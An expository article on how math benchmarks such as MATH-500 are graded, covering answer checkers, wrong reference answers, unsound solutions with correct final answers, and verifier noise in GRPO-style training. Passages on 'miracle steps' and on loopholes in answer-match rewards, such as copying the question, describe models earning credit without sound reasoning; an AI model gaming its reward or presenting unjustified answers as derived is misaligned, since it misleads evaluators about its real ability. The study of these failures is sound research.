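In another case, Math-Verify rejected `\dfrac{1}{4}` against the reference `\frac{1}{4}`, while the standard grader accepted it. Math-Verify normally treats these as equal, so it probably failed to extract the answer correctly. Xin found that Math-Verify accepts `\dfrac{1}{2}` when it searches for LaTeX but rejects it when it searches only for plain expressions. An answer passed to Math-Verify without dollar signs or a box can fail in the same way.

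The audit gives examples but no overall rate, though the scores show how much the results depend on the checker. Each figure below is the instruction-tuned model's score minus the pretrained model's, in percentage points. A problem counts as solved if the checker accepts any of 20 attempts.

| Model | Standard grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −10.8 | −0.8 |
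| Llama 3 70B | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi K2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

Under the standard grader, instruction tuning appears to make the two Qwen models much worse, but under Math-Verify the difference between the base and instruction-tuned versions almost disappears. Munjal and colleagues also point out that this difference changes sign for Kimi K2, but 0.4 points is only two problems out of 500. Math-Verify can also give a lower score than the standard grader, as it does for the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, which gets 89.4% under Math-Verify and 95.2% under the standard grader.

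Answer extraction also differed between the two kinds of model. The instruction-tuned models had to put their answers in JSON, a data format, while a small language model picked out the pretrained models' answers. JSON treats a backslash as a special character, so `\frac` can lose its first two characters unless the model doubles the backslash. It is unclear whether this happened here, but each gap is between scores based on differently extracted answers, even when the final comparison was the same.

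### Wrong and ambiguous reference answers

Sometimes the checker rejects a correct answer because the reference answer is wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues found errors of this kind in fifteen benchmarks. In one problem from SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, Jake brought 6 balloons to the park and bought 3 more there. The question is how many he brought, and the stored answer is 9 instead of 6.

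A formatting error in the stored answer can also make a checker reject a correct response. *ASyMOB* (2025), a benchmark of symbolic algebra, describes a problem from the competition set OlympiadBench whose solution is y = ½√x. The stored answer has a stray comma, "½, √x", so an automatic checker parses it as two answers and rejects the correct one. The same paper cites estimates that up to 5–10% of items in existing mathematics benchmarks have labelling or formatting errors.

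The rate in MATH seems to be much lower. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, gave 114 models a multiple-choice version of 4,894 MATH problems. They looked for problems on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to choose the reference answer, a sign that the reference may be wrong. They found 21 and reviewed the 16 strongest cases by hand. In all 16, two of the options were the same answer in different notation. In one case, both options were the polar coordinates (4, π), but the code for one had an extra space.

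The same method did find wrong references in GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. In one problem, two neighbours each eat 4 apples a day, and the reference for 30 days is 150 instead of 240. The lack of such cases in MATH is therefore evidence that its references are correct, but the method has two limits. Models that have memorized a wrong reference will choose it, so the error goes unnoticed. The multiple-choice options also show the expected form of the answer, which hides many ambiguities.

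Land and Bikel print an ambiguous problem from MATH. It gives the determinant of a matrix as −1 and asks for the determinant of 7 times the matrix. The reference answer is −49, which is correct for a 2 × 2 matrix, but the question apparently does not state the size. Some models answered −7ⁿ, which is correct for an n × n matrix.

High scores also limit how many references can be wrong. If 5–10% of the 500 references were wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would score only 90–95%, yet Artificial Analysis measured 99.4% for GPT-5. Unless GPT-5 had memorized wrong references, at most three of the 500 could be wrong. *Dataset*, a page of notes on MATH-500, reports that the much weaker DeepSeekMath-7B models also match over 99% of the references when given up to 1,024 attempts. This is weaker evidence, since a model with that many attempts can match a wrong reference by accident.

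When a reference answer is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly loses 0.2 points, so the error lowers the maximum score for correct answers but doesn't change the ranking much. A model that instead reproduces the wrong answer gains 0.2 points and may have seen the test data. Training on wrong references has different consequences, which a later section covers.

### How to audit a checker

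An evaluator can find most of these problems by reading a modest number of rejected responses. The procedure below works for a single score or a comparison of several models.

1. **Test the checker on the references.** Submit each reference answer as if a model had written it, in the format that the prompt requests. Every one should pass. Xin cites a Hugging Face guide in which one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own references.
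2. **Draw a random sample of rejected responses.** Take about 100 for each model, or all of them if there are fewer. Record crashes and timeouts separately from ordinary rejections. Also read a smaller sample of accepted responses, to catch false acceptances.
3. **Judge each answer from the question.** The reader should see the question, the reference and the response, but not the model's name. *AutoVerifier* (2026), a study of answer checking, used a similar method on 80 disputed verdicts. Its authors hid the checker's reasons from the reader, and another author reviewed each decision.
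4. **Sort the rejections by cause.** Useful categories are answer not found, answer not parsed, equality not recognized, reference wrong or ambiguous, and answer really wrong. *AutoVerifier* also has a category for questions with several valid answers.
5. **Estimate recall.** Let A be the number of accepted responses, R the number of rejected ones, and f the share of the rejected sample that was in fact correct. If the accepted sample contains no errors, recall is about A / (A + R × f).
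6. **Repeat this for every row of the comparison.** Use the same prompt, extraction rule and checker throughout. If recall differs between two models by enough to explain the gap in their scores, improve the checker and rescore both.

For example, the line-or-box checker accepted 3,126 of the untrained Qwen3-8B's 4,000 responses and rejected 874. If a reader checked 100 of the rejected responses and found 80 correct, about 699 of the 874 would be false rejections, and recall would be 3,126 / 3,825, or 82%. The 95% confidence interval for that 80%, using the Wilson formula for proportions, is 71% to 87%, which puts recall between 80% and 83%. The range for recall is narrow because only the number of correct responses among the 874 rejected ones is estimated.

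The measured recall applies only to these 4,000 responses, which are eight attempts at each of 500 problems. A checker that rejects one attempt at a problem tends to reject the others too, so the responses provide less evidence about new problems than responses to 4,000 separate problems would. Recall may also be different on the data used in training, where some developers have a small model such as TinyV recheck rejected answers.

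Evaluators should publish any corrected references separately and report scores under both the original and corrected versions. *AutoVerifier* kept the original labels for its benchmark scores and used the hand judgments only for diagnosis. A repaired checker needs a new version number. Liquid AI, for instance, ties its answer parser and checker to a numbered version of its evaluation dataset, 2026.10.1.

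## When the final answer and the reasoning disagree

Final-answer matching grades only the final answer, so a nearly correct derivation can score 0 and an unsound solution can score 1, even with a perfect checker and perfect reference answers.

### One slip and a score of zero

In one problem that Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. If the numerator is x, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14. A model that did these steps correctly but then wrote x = −14 would get a 0 under final-answer matching.

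The PRM800K labels show that a failed solution can contain many correct steps. The labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. In the second phase of the project, which produced about 95% of the labels, only 13.2% of the solutions ended correctly, yet 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct.

The 13.2% is not the model's accuracy, because the team deliberately picked wrong-answer solutions that its reward model rated highly, since those would improve the reward model the most. Some of the correct solutions were included only because the automatic grader had wrongly rejected them.

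The 74.1% counts steps only up to the first negative one, where labelling stopped. If a 12-step solution goes wrong at step 9, it adds eight correct steps and one wrong one, and the last three steps are left out. Each failed solution therefore adds only one negative label, and since solutions average more than ten labels, negative labels can make up at most about 8% of the total. The other steps outside the 74.1% were probably neutral, meaning they were also valid.

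Stopping at the first error makes sense because it is unclear whether to call later steps correct when they build on a mistake. In an example from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well models find errors in solutions, a step finds x = 2 when x should be 3, and later steps may apply valid algebra to the wrong value. The 74.1% therefore measures how much sound work came before the first error, and does not show that the solutions were one correction away from the right answer.

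Selecting convincing solutions probably also raised the figure. In *ProcessBench*, which did not select for convincing solutions, flawed solutions to MATH problems averaged 6.8 steps, and a large share of the first errors were in the first four. One problem is to find the integer n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The model Qwen2-7B correctly reduced 568° to 208°, then applied a false rule, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which leads to 28 instead of 152. This is more than a slip, because the same rule would give wrong answers to similar problems.

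Slips may be the less common cause of a 0. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) used GPT-5 to sort the wrong responses of five Qwen models on MATH-500 and three small contest sets. GPT-5 classed 58.4% of them as "reasoning collapse", in which the solution silently goes off course, rather than as surface-level mistakes. Larger models made fewer errors, but collapses still made up between 55% and 62% of them. These figures depend on GPT-5's judgment alone.

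### Six kinds of unsound solution

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied how a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, rewarding it when its final answer matched the reference answer. The trained model then wrote four solutions to each of 170 problems, 50 from MATH-500 and the rest from the AIME, the AMC and OlympiadBench. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of error types, and four human annotators classified the solutions and refined the list.

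| Kind | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x |
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | divides by x without checking that x is not zero; the solution is x = 2 |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, which happens to be true |
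| Numerical coincidence | 22 | cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
| Miracle steps | 21 | writes the correct x = 1003 after some confused steps, with no justification |

A single response can contain several of these errors. The form of the answer can also make a wrong solution more likely to match the correct answer by coincidence. Some contest problems ask for m + n, where m/n is a probability in lowest terms. In one case, the model found a probability of 9/20 when the correct one was 7/22, but m + n is 29 for both.

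Another coincidentally correct answer came from a problem in which a point goes through the same three moves six times: reflect it in the x-axis, move it up 2 units, and reflect it in the y-axis. The point ends at (−7, −1), and the problem asks where it started. The model counted each move as a full round, so it undid six moves, or two rounds, instead of six rounds. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still correct because two rounds return any point to its original position. The same method would have given a wrong answer for five rounds.

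### Correct answers without any working

To investigate where the correct answer comes from when a solution contains a miracle step, Mang and colleagues made the model give a final answer with no working. They used beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations as the model writes, to collect 64 candidate answers per problem. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the dataset. The share was 83% for problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of unsound solution.

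Mang and colleagues consider memorization a likely contributor. The model may have seen the problem and its answer during pretraining and be able to recall the answer but not the derivation. When its reasoning fails, it can jump to the remembered result. They argue that three other explanations are not enough on their own:

- **Easy problems.** On the harder sets, the model solves fewer than 20% of problems in one attempt even with full working.
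- **Lucky guesses.** AIME answers range from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the correct one only about 6% of the time.
- **Rough estimates from cues in the question.** These should work less well on OlympiadBench, where answers can be formulas or functions, but the correct answer appeared about as often there.

The third argument is weak, and one of the paper's own examples counts against it. An AIME problem asks for the product of two sides of a triangle whose circumscribed circle has radius 13. The answer is 468, and 12 of the 13 model candidates that the paper prints are multiples of 13. The model apparently used the heuristic that the answer should be a multiple of 13. Checking whether the answer appears anywhere among 64 candidates is also a loose test of memory, because a memorized answer would usually rank near the top.

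The gap between 83% and 63% is also uncertain. If it was calculated from the 21 cases in the table, it amounts to about four problems. The two groups may also differ in difficulty or source. Mang and colleagues describe the link to memorization as correlational. A better test would repeat the probe on contest problems written after the model's release, which the model could still answer using heuristics but could not have memorized. The result does show that the model can often produce the correct answer without a derivation, and an answer-match reward does not discourage this.

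### How common unsound solutions are

The best evidence comes from studies in which people read solutions with correct answers and looked for errors. A third such study, *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), introduces MathOlympiadEval, a set of 204 competition problems, 146 of which have a final answer. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained on answer rewards, got 117 of the 146 right, but only 58 of those solutions were sound.

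| Problems | Graded by | Correct-answer solutions | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | Zheng and colleagues | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH test set | Zheng and colleagues | 500 | 18.8% |
| MATH-500, 50 problems | Mang and colleagues | 316 | 13.9% |
| AIME 2024 | Mang and colleagues | 71 | 40.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Zheng and colleagues | 500 | 32.2% |
| OlympiadBench, 50 problems | Mang and colleagues | 236 | 52.5% |
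| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | Zheng and colleagues | 500 | 51.8% |
| MathOlympiadEval | Guo and colleagues | 117 | 50.4% |

Zheng and colleagues used twelve open Qwen and Llama models from 2024. The rows from Mang and colleagues combine two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained with an answer-matching reward and the other with a rubric-based reward. For problems like those in MATH-500, the two studies found similar unsound shares, from 14% to 19%. Studies of training, covered in a later section, found shares of 26% and 20% to 40%.

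The share of correct answers with unsound reasoning rises sharply with difficulty. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, where they graded solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-72B to 100 MATH-500 problems, the AIME and Omni-MATH. The type of model also mattered. On the AIME, the share was higher for the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B than for a mathematics model with only 1.5 billion parameters, mostly because Llama skipped steps and made logical errors.

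In the most extreme result in MathOlympiadEval, the models gave 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but none of the 13 solutions was sound. Olympiad problems often ask for every function or number with some property, and the answer can be easy to guess while the proof is very hard, so this result is weak evidence about MATH-500. The paper also states that 57.7% of its sampled solutions to problems from OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset, contain flaws. But its results table gives 57.7% as the share of correct-answer solutions that were sound, so the flawed share was probably 42.3%.

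Models with similar final-answer accuracy can differ widely in how often their proofs are valid. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked models for full proofs on 2025 contest problems that have final answers. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer accuracy. When the proof also had to be valid, o3's accuracy dropped by almost 30%, to 59.5%, while Gemini's dropped by 8%.

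### The leading models of 2025

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models on 32 problems. Each model wrote one solution per problem, and annotators checked the solutions with correct final answers.

| Model | Correct answers | Unsound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 13.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 29.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42.3% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48.0% |

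These rates are not typical, because the team selected problems on which bad reasoning can lead to the right answer. It chose the 32 problems because the small Qwen model had answered each one correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only through unsound solutions. The results show that stronger models can make the same mistakes, but the rates can't be generalized to all 500 problems of MATH-500.

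The samples are also small, with 95% confidence intervals of 5% to 31% for GPT-5 and 30% to 67% for o4-mini. Annotators noted that o4-mini's solutions were often too brief to assess fully, so its share may partly reflect missing explanations. OpenAI does not publish its models' full reasoning, so an incomplete written solution may summarize sound work that the annotators couldn't see.

One of the 32 problems asks how many pairs of positive real numbers a and b satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is at least 32ab, with equality only when a = 1/2 and b = 1, so the answer is 1.

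Claude Sonnet 4 found this pair by trial, listed a few other attempts that failed, and gave the pair as the only solution. GPT-5 did not account for a zero denominator when simplifying the equation. Both received full marks for their final answers.

### Newer models

The human-graded results for MATH problems come from models well behind the best of 2026. Evidence on newer models comes mostly from model judges, which are much cheaper but can miss unsound solutions or flag sound ones. In a comparison by Mang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 388 solutions as unsound, and human annotators agreed on 295. On the MATH-500 problems, it caught all 44 unsound solutions but also flagged 50 that the annotators considered sound. Relying on its verdicts alone would have raised the estimated share of unsound solutions from 13.9% to 29.7%.

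Other judges are too lenient. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduced CoT-Pass@k, a version of pass@k that counts a correct answer only if a model judge approves the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) applied this metric to the AIME 2026 in three languages and to a Turkish olympiad. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, approved 61.6% of the correct-answer solutions from Qwen2.5 models and 94.8% from the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. This would suggest that the share of correct-answer solutions with unsound reasoning fell from 38% to 5%.

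The same study gives a reason to doubt the 5%. Taşaltı and colleagues took 720 solutions with correct answers and changed one number in the middle of each, so that the surrounding steps no longer supported it. The judge approved 98% of the solutions both before and after the change. When they changed only the final answer, approval fell to 34%. When they put the same wrong answer throughout the solution, approval rose to 54%, although the solution contained more errors. The judge was apparently checking mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agreed.

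The test is imperfect because one changed number in a long solution can look like a typo, and the team did not check by hand whether later steps depended on it. The judge also rejected more than a third of the older models' solutions, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. But because the judge misses errors of this kind, its verdicts are not enough to establish that only 5% of the newer solutions are unsound.

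*IMProofBench* (2025) tests much harder, research-level mathematics, and 40 of its questions have both a final-answer part and a proof that people grade. GPT-5.4, a more recent model, scored 75% on the final answers. The correlation between answer scores and the graders' marks for the proofs was 0.51, so the answers were a useful but rough guide to proof quality.

### Whether a harmless gap should count

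The share of solutions judged unsound also depends on how strict the graders are. Guo and colleagues required every step to follow from the problem and the earlier steps. Wang and colleagues let annotators ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, but counted missing essential steps as errors. Dekoninck and colleagues wrote rules on acceptable omissions to prevent overly strict grading.

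Mang and colleagues applied a strict standard. In one solution to the problem about the moving point, the rubric-trained model correctly proved that two rounds return the point to its original position, and concluded that six rounds do too. It then listed all six rounds as a check and wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) for one point. Mang and colleagues counted this solution as a case of outcome irrelevance, although the proof was complete before the check began.

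Outcome irrelevance and neglected preconditions make up 49 of the 131 errors in their first table. Many teachers would take off a mark for these errors but still accept the solution. If the same mix applied to the MATH-500 problems, excluding them would lower the share of unsound solutions from 13.9% to about 9%.

Expert graders make mistakes too, even with clear rules. Dekoninck and colleagues recruited former olympiad contestants and finalists in national selections, and had two of them grade about a tenth of the proofs. The two graders agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time. When most solutions are sound, this error rate can noticeably inflate the share graded as unsound. If graders err 5% of the time in both directions, a true unsound share of 10% will appear as 14%.

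Zheng and colleagues reduced such errors by requiring three annotators with doctoral-level training to agree. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which fewer than three of five annotators agreed, so their 18.8% figure excludes many disputed cases.

Whether a gap in the reasoning matters depends on what the score is for. If the task is to write a proof, a missing case is an error even if that case turns out to be impossible. If the score is meant to predict how often a model will answer new problems correctly, a gap matters when the same method would fail with different numbers. Cancelling the sixes in 16/62 gives 1/2, which is wrong. Dividing by x without checking for zero usually works, but it loses a solution of x² = 2x. A slip in an optional check after a complete proof doesn't affect the answer. If a study counts each kind of error separately, as Mang and colleagues did, readers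 can apply their own standard.

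## Using the answer match as a training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its name from Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for training language models. As Gupta and Joshi recount, the approach spread after DeepSeek used rule-based rewards to train DeepSeek-R1, and most open reasoning models now rely on it. One training step works as follows:

1. The current model writes several rollouts for each problem in a batch.
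2. A checker compares each rollout's final answer with the reference answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the same problem.
4. It adjusts the model so that rollouts above their group's average become more probable and those below it become less probable.

The next training step starts from the adjusted model. The adjustment applies to the whole rollout, so it also reinforces any faulty steps in an accepted solution.

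Studies from late 2026 still use this basic design. *SpeCal* (2026) trains models for 500 steps with eight rollouts per problem, and Math-Verify supplies the only outcome reward. It omits extra rewards for format and length because a model could learn to exploit them. *PAIR* (2026) trains on the original 7,500 MATH training problems, except near-duplicates of MATH-500 problems. Its checker gives a 0 whenever the parser crashes, so a correct answer that crashes the parser counts as a failure.

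Developers choose this reward largely because datasets such as MATH already contain the reference answers, and nobody has to label individual steps, as people did for PRM800K. A model can still exploit some loopholes, such as copying the question on a factoring problem, but developers widely assume that the reward is hard to game because confident prose has no effect on a program that compares two short answers.

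### A group of eight rollouts

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the rollout's probability:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes eight rollouts for a problem and three are correct. With a perfect checker, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The table shows how a single checking error changes the advantages in this group and in three others.

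| Group of eight | Rollouts with reward 1 | Rollouts with reward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct, no errors | three correct: +1.29 | five wrong: −0.77 |
| Three correct, one of them rejected | two correct: +1.73 | one correct, five wrong: −0.58 |
| Three correct, one wrong answer accepted | three correct, one wrong: +1.00 | four wrong: −1.00 |
| One correct, rejected | none | all eight: 0 |
| None correct, one wrong answer accepted | one wrong: +2.65 | seven wrong: −0.38 |
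| All eight correct, one rejected | seven correct: +0.38 | one correct: −2.65 |

Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which makes all of these advantages about 6% smaller.

In the second row, the model learns to avoid a correct solution and puts more weight on the two the checker accepted. The last two rows show the largest distortions. On a problem the model cannot solve, one false acceptance gives a wrong answer an advantage of +2.65. On a problem the model always solves, a perfect checker would give no signal, but one false rejection pushes strongly against the rejected rollout. If only that rollout's notation is unusual, the model mostly learns to avoid the notation.

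Often every rollout in a group gets the same reward. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) sampled 24,998 groups of eight rollouts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on problems from MATH and two other datasets. In about 65% of the groups, all eight rewards were equal, mostly because the problems vary so much in difficulty. Such a group can still change the model slightly if training includes a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting version. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves these groups out.

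### What error rates do to the average update

Let p be the model's success rate on a problem. The checker accepts a share TPR of the correct answers (the true-positive rate, which is the same as recall) and a share FPR of the wrong ones (the false-positive rate). The mean reward is then

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + pJ, where J = TPR − FPR.

J, called Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. On average, a correct rollout's reward is (1 − p)J above the mean and a wrong rollout's is pJ below it, so the two are J apart. GRPO divides these differences from the mean by the rewards' standard deviation σ, so the gap between the two advantages is J/σ. Since every reward is 0 or 1, σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q is the mean reward. These are averages over many rollouts, and any one group of eight will differ from them.

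For example, the rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct MATH-500 answers and accepted no wrong ones has J = 0.896. At a success rate of 3/8, its errors shrink the gap from 2.07 to 1.90 (8%). At a success rate of 95%, they shrink it from 4.59 to 2.52 (45%). True rewards hardly vary on an easy problem, so σ is small and dividing by it makes the gap larger. False rejections make the rewards vary more, which raises σ and removes much of that increase. A checker with a fixed recall therefore weakens the signal more as the model improves.

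### Does the sign of J decide the outcome?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used the gap J/σ to predict how a whole training run would go. In the simplest version of their analysis, the model writes either a correct or a wrong solution, and its success rate changes according to

dp/dt = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here t is training time and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because GRPO learns by comparing correct and wrong rollouts, so it needs both. The other appears because a model's probabilities change slowly near 0 and 1.

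Every factor except J is positive, so the success rate rises towards 100% if J is above zero and falls towards 0% if J is below zero. If J is zero, the success rate drifts without improving. Random errors that leave J above zero would therefore slow training without changing where it ends. The paper estimates that training at J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as at J = 1, assuming σ stays the same.

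The prediction depends on several assumptions:

- Errors are random. A rollout's chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether its answer is correct.
- Each update is small and uses fresh rollouts from the current model.
- The model already solves the problem occasionally, because GRPO cannot reinforce a solution that it never samples.
- There is no KL penalty. With one, the success rate settles at a level that depends on J, so errors also lower the final accuracy.

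Rad and colleagues tested the analysis on Python programming, where unit tests decide whether a solution is correct. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty, and flipped the test results at random to produce chosen error rates. The table gives pass@1 on 594 other problems after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs per setting.

| J | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Pass@1 | Change from the start |
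|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 points |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 points |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 points |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 points |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 points |

The directions match the prediction, though only one setting has a negative J. All the runs stopped after two passes through the data, so the results do not show that the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly fast for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer responses, which hit the length limit and got a reward of 0 even when they were on course to be correct. That would have lowered J further.

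The two settings with J = 0.3 gave different results, and the difference in σ may explain why. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the formula gives a gap of 1.56 when all the errors are false rejections but only 0.68 when they are all false acceptances. More generally, for the same J, false acceptances shrink the gap more than false rejections do when the success rate is below one half, and the reverse is true above one half.

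This may help explain an apparent contradiction. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that false rejections did more damage than false acceptances in tests with two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The formula predicts that result if the models solved most of these easier problems for much of their training. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

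The same study also provides evidence against the idea that more computation can make up for a noisy reward. As the researchers increased the rollouts per problem, the accuracy gap between training with noisy and clean rewards persisted, and the benefit of extra rollouts shrank quickly. This does not quite refute the analysis by Rad and colleagues, in which extra rollouts mainly make each update more precise. A more direct test of their analysis would keep the number of rollouts fixed and train for many more steps.

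J also does not determine how much accuracy a model loses. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the trainers flipped all the rewards for a random share of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.9% with none flipped. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the trainer knows TPR and FPR, a simple formula removes the average error from the reward. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, adapted it from methods for training classifiers on mislabelled data:

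corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

The corrected reward averages (TPR − FPR)/J = 1 for correct rollouts, whose observed reward averages TPR, and 0 for wrong rollouts, whose observed reward averages FPR. For example, the team estimated that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model from Nvidia, accepts 2.0% of wrong solutions and rejects 39.2% of correct ones, so J is 0.588. An accepted rollout then gets a corrected reward of 0.98/0.588 = 1.67, and a rejected one gets −0.02/0.588 = −0.03.

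In standard GRPO, however, this correction cancels out. It subtracts the same number from every reward and divides every reward by the same number. GRPO undoes the subtraction when it subtracts the group mean, and undoes the division when it divides by the group standard deviation. In the group with two accepted rollouts, the corrected rewards of 1.67 and −0.03 have a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.74, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58.

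Estimating a separate pair of error rates for each problem would not help, because all the rollouts in a group answer the same problem. The correction cancels out unless J is negative, in which case it reverses every advantage, or the error rates differ between rollouts in the same group.

El Mansouri and colleagues point out this cancellation and suggest two ways to avoid it. One is Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The correction then multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate, apart from the KL penalty.

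The other way keeps the division but replaces the observed standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without errors. With AceMath's error rates, the advantages in the group with two accepted rollouts become +2.27 and −0.76. This corrects the average size of the update but does not show which verdicts were wrong, so if one of the six rejected rollouts was correct, the update pushes it down harder than before.

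In their experiments with Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy but usually did not fully restore it. The first three rows below use random flips, and the last uses AceMath's own errors.

| Model | Test | J | Uncorrected | Corrected | Without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 0.3 | 24.9% | 31.6% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH | 0.3 | 52.6% | 53.0% | 52.8% |
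| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 0.588 | 52.5% | 59.2% | 65.7% |

To estimate the error rates for the last row, the team set aside 20% of the training problems and made wrong solutions by changing numbers in correct ones. A model's own mistakes may be harder for the reward model to detect than these altered solutions, so the true false positive rate could be higher.

The team's experiments with standard GRPO also give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. In some runs, the team applied the correction but still divided by the ordinary standard deviation, which should be equivalent to no correction. Yet with one reward model, accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 76.5% without the correction. The team took this 3.7-point drop as evidence that the correction needs the adjusted standard deviation, but by their own cancellation argument, it is more likely to reflect chance or a detail of the code.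 The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points over no correction with the two reward models. These gains are smaller than the drop, so they are weak evidence that the correction works.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of correction. The backward correction, like the formula above, recovers the true reward on average and requires both error rates. It becomes unstable as J approaches zero because dividing by a small J magnifies random variation.

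The forward correction needs only the share of correct answers that the checker rejects (FNR). It reweights the rollouts so that the average update points in the right direction, but does not restore the update's size. An accepted rollout gets a weight of FNR and a rejected one gets FNR − 1. Whatever FPR is, these weights average 0 for correct rollouts and −J for wrong ones, so on average the update lowers the probability of wrong solutions. The weights equal the reward plus a constant, so subtracting the group mean would cancel this correction too. Cai and colleagues apply both corrections after normalizing the group, according to Gupta and Joshi.

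To estimate the false negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers, about 10% according to Gupta and Joshi. In Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, the forward correction scored 31.2 when the errors depended on answer format, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real checkers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used the model's own wrong answers as reference answers, and there the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

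### Errors that depend on the problem and the format

The rollouts in a group answer the same problem, so their answers tend to share a form. If the checker handles that form badly, it tends to misgrade several of them at once.

Xin measured this clustering in the groups from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, where 0 would mean no clustering and 1 would mean that a group's verdicts are all right or all wrong. At 0.53, eight verdicts provide about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones (8/(1 + 7 × 0.53)). The correlation was close to zero for answers with units written as text, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Xin notes that some of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between problems, which would produce clustering even if errors on each problem were independent.

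Error rates also depend on the form of the answer, which a single overall TPR does not show. On a sample of human-labelled responses, exact string comparison was correct for 89.0% of answers with square roots but only 60.3% of answers with units written as text.

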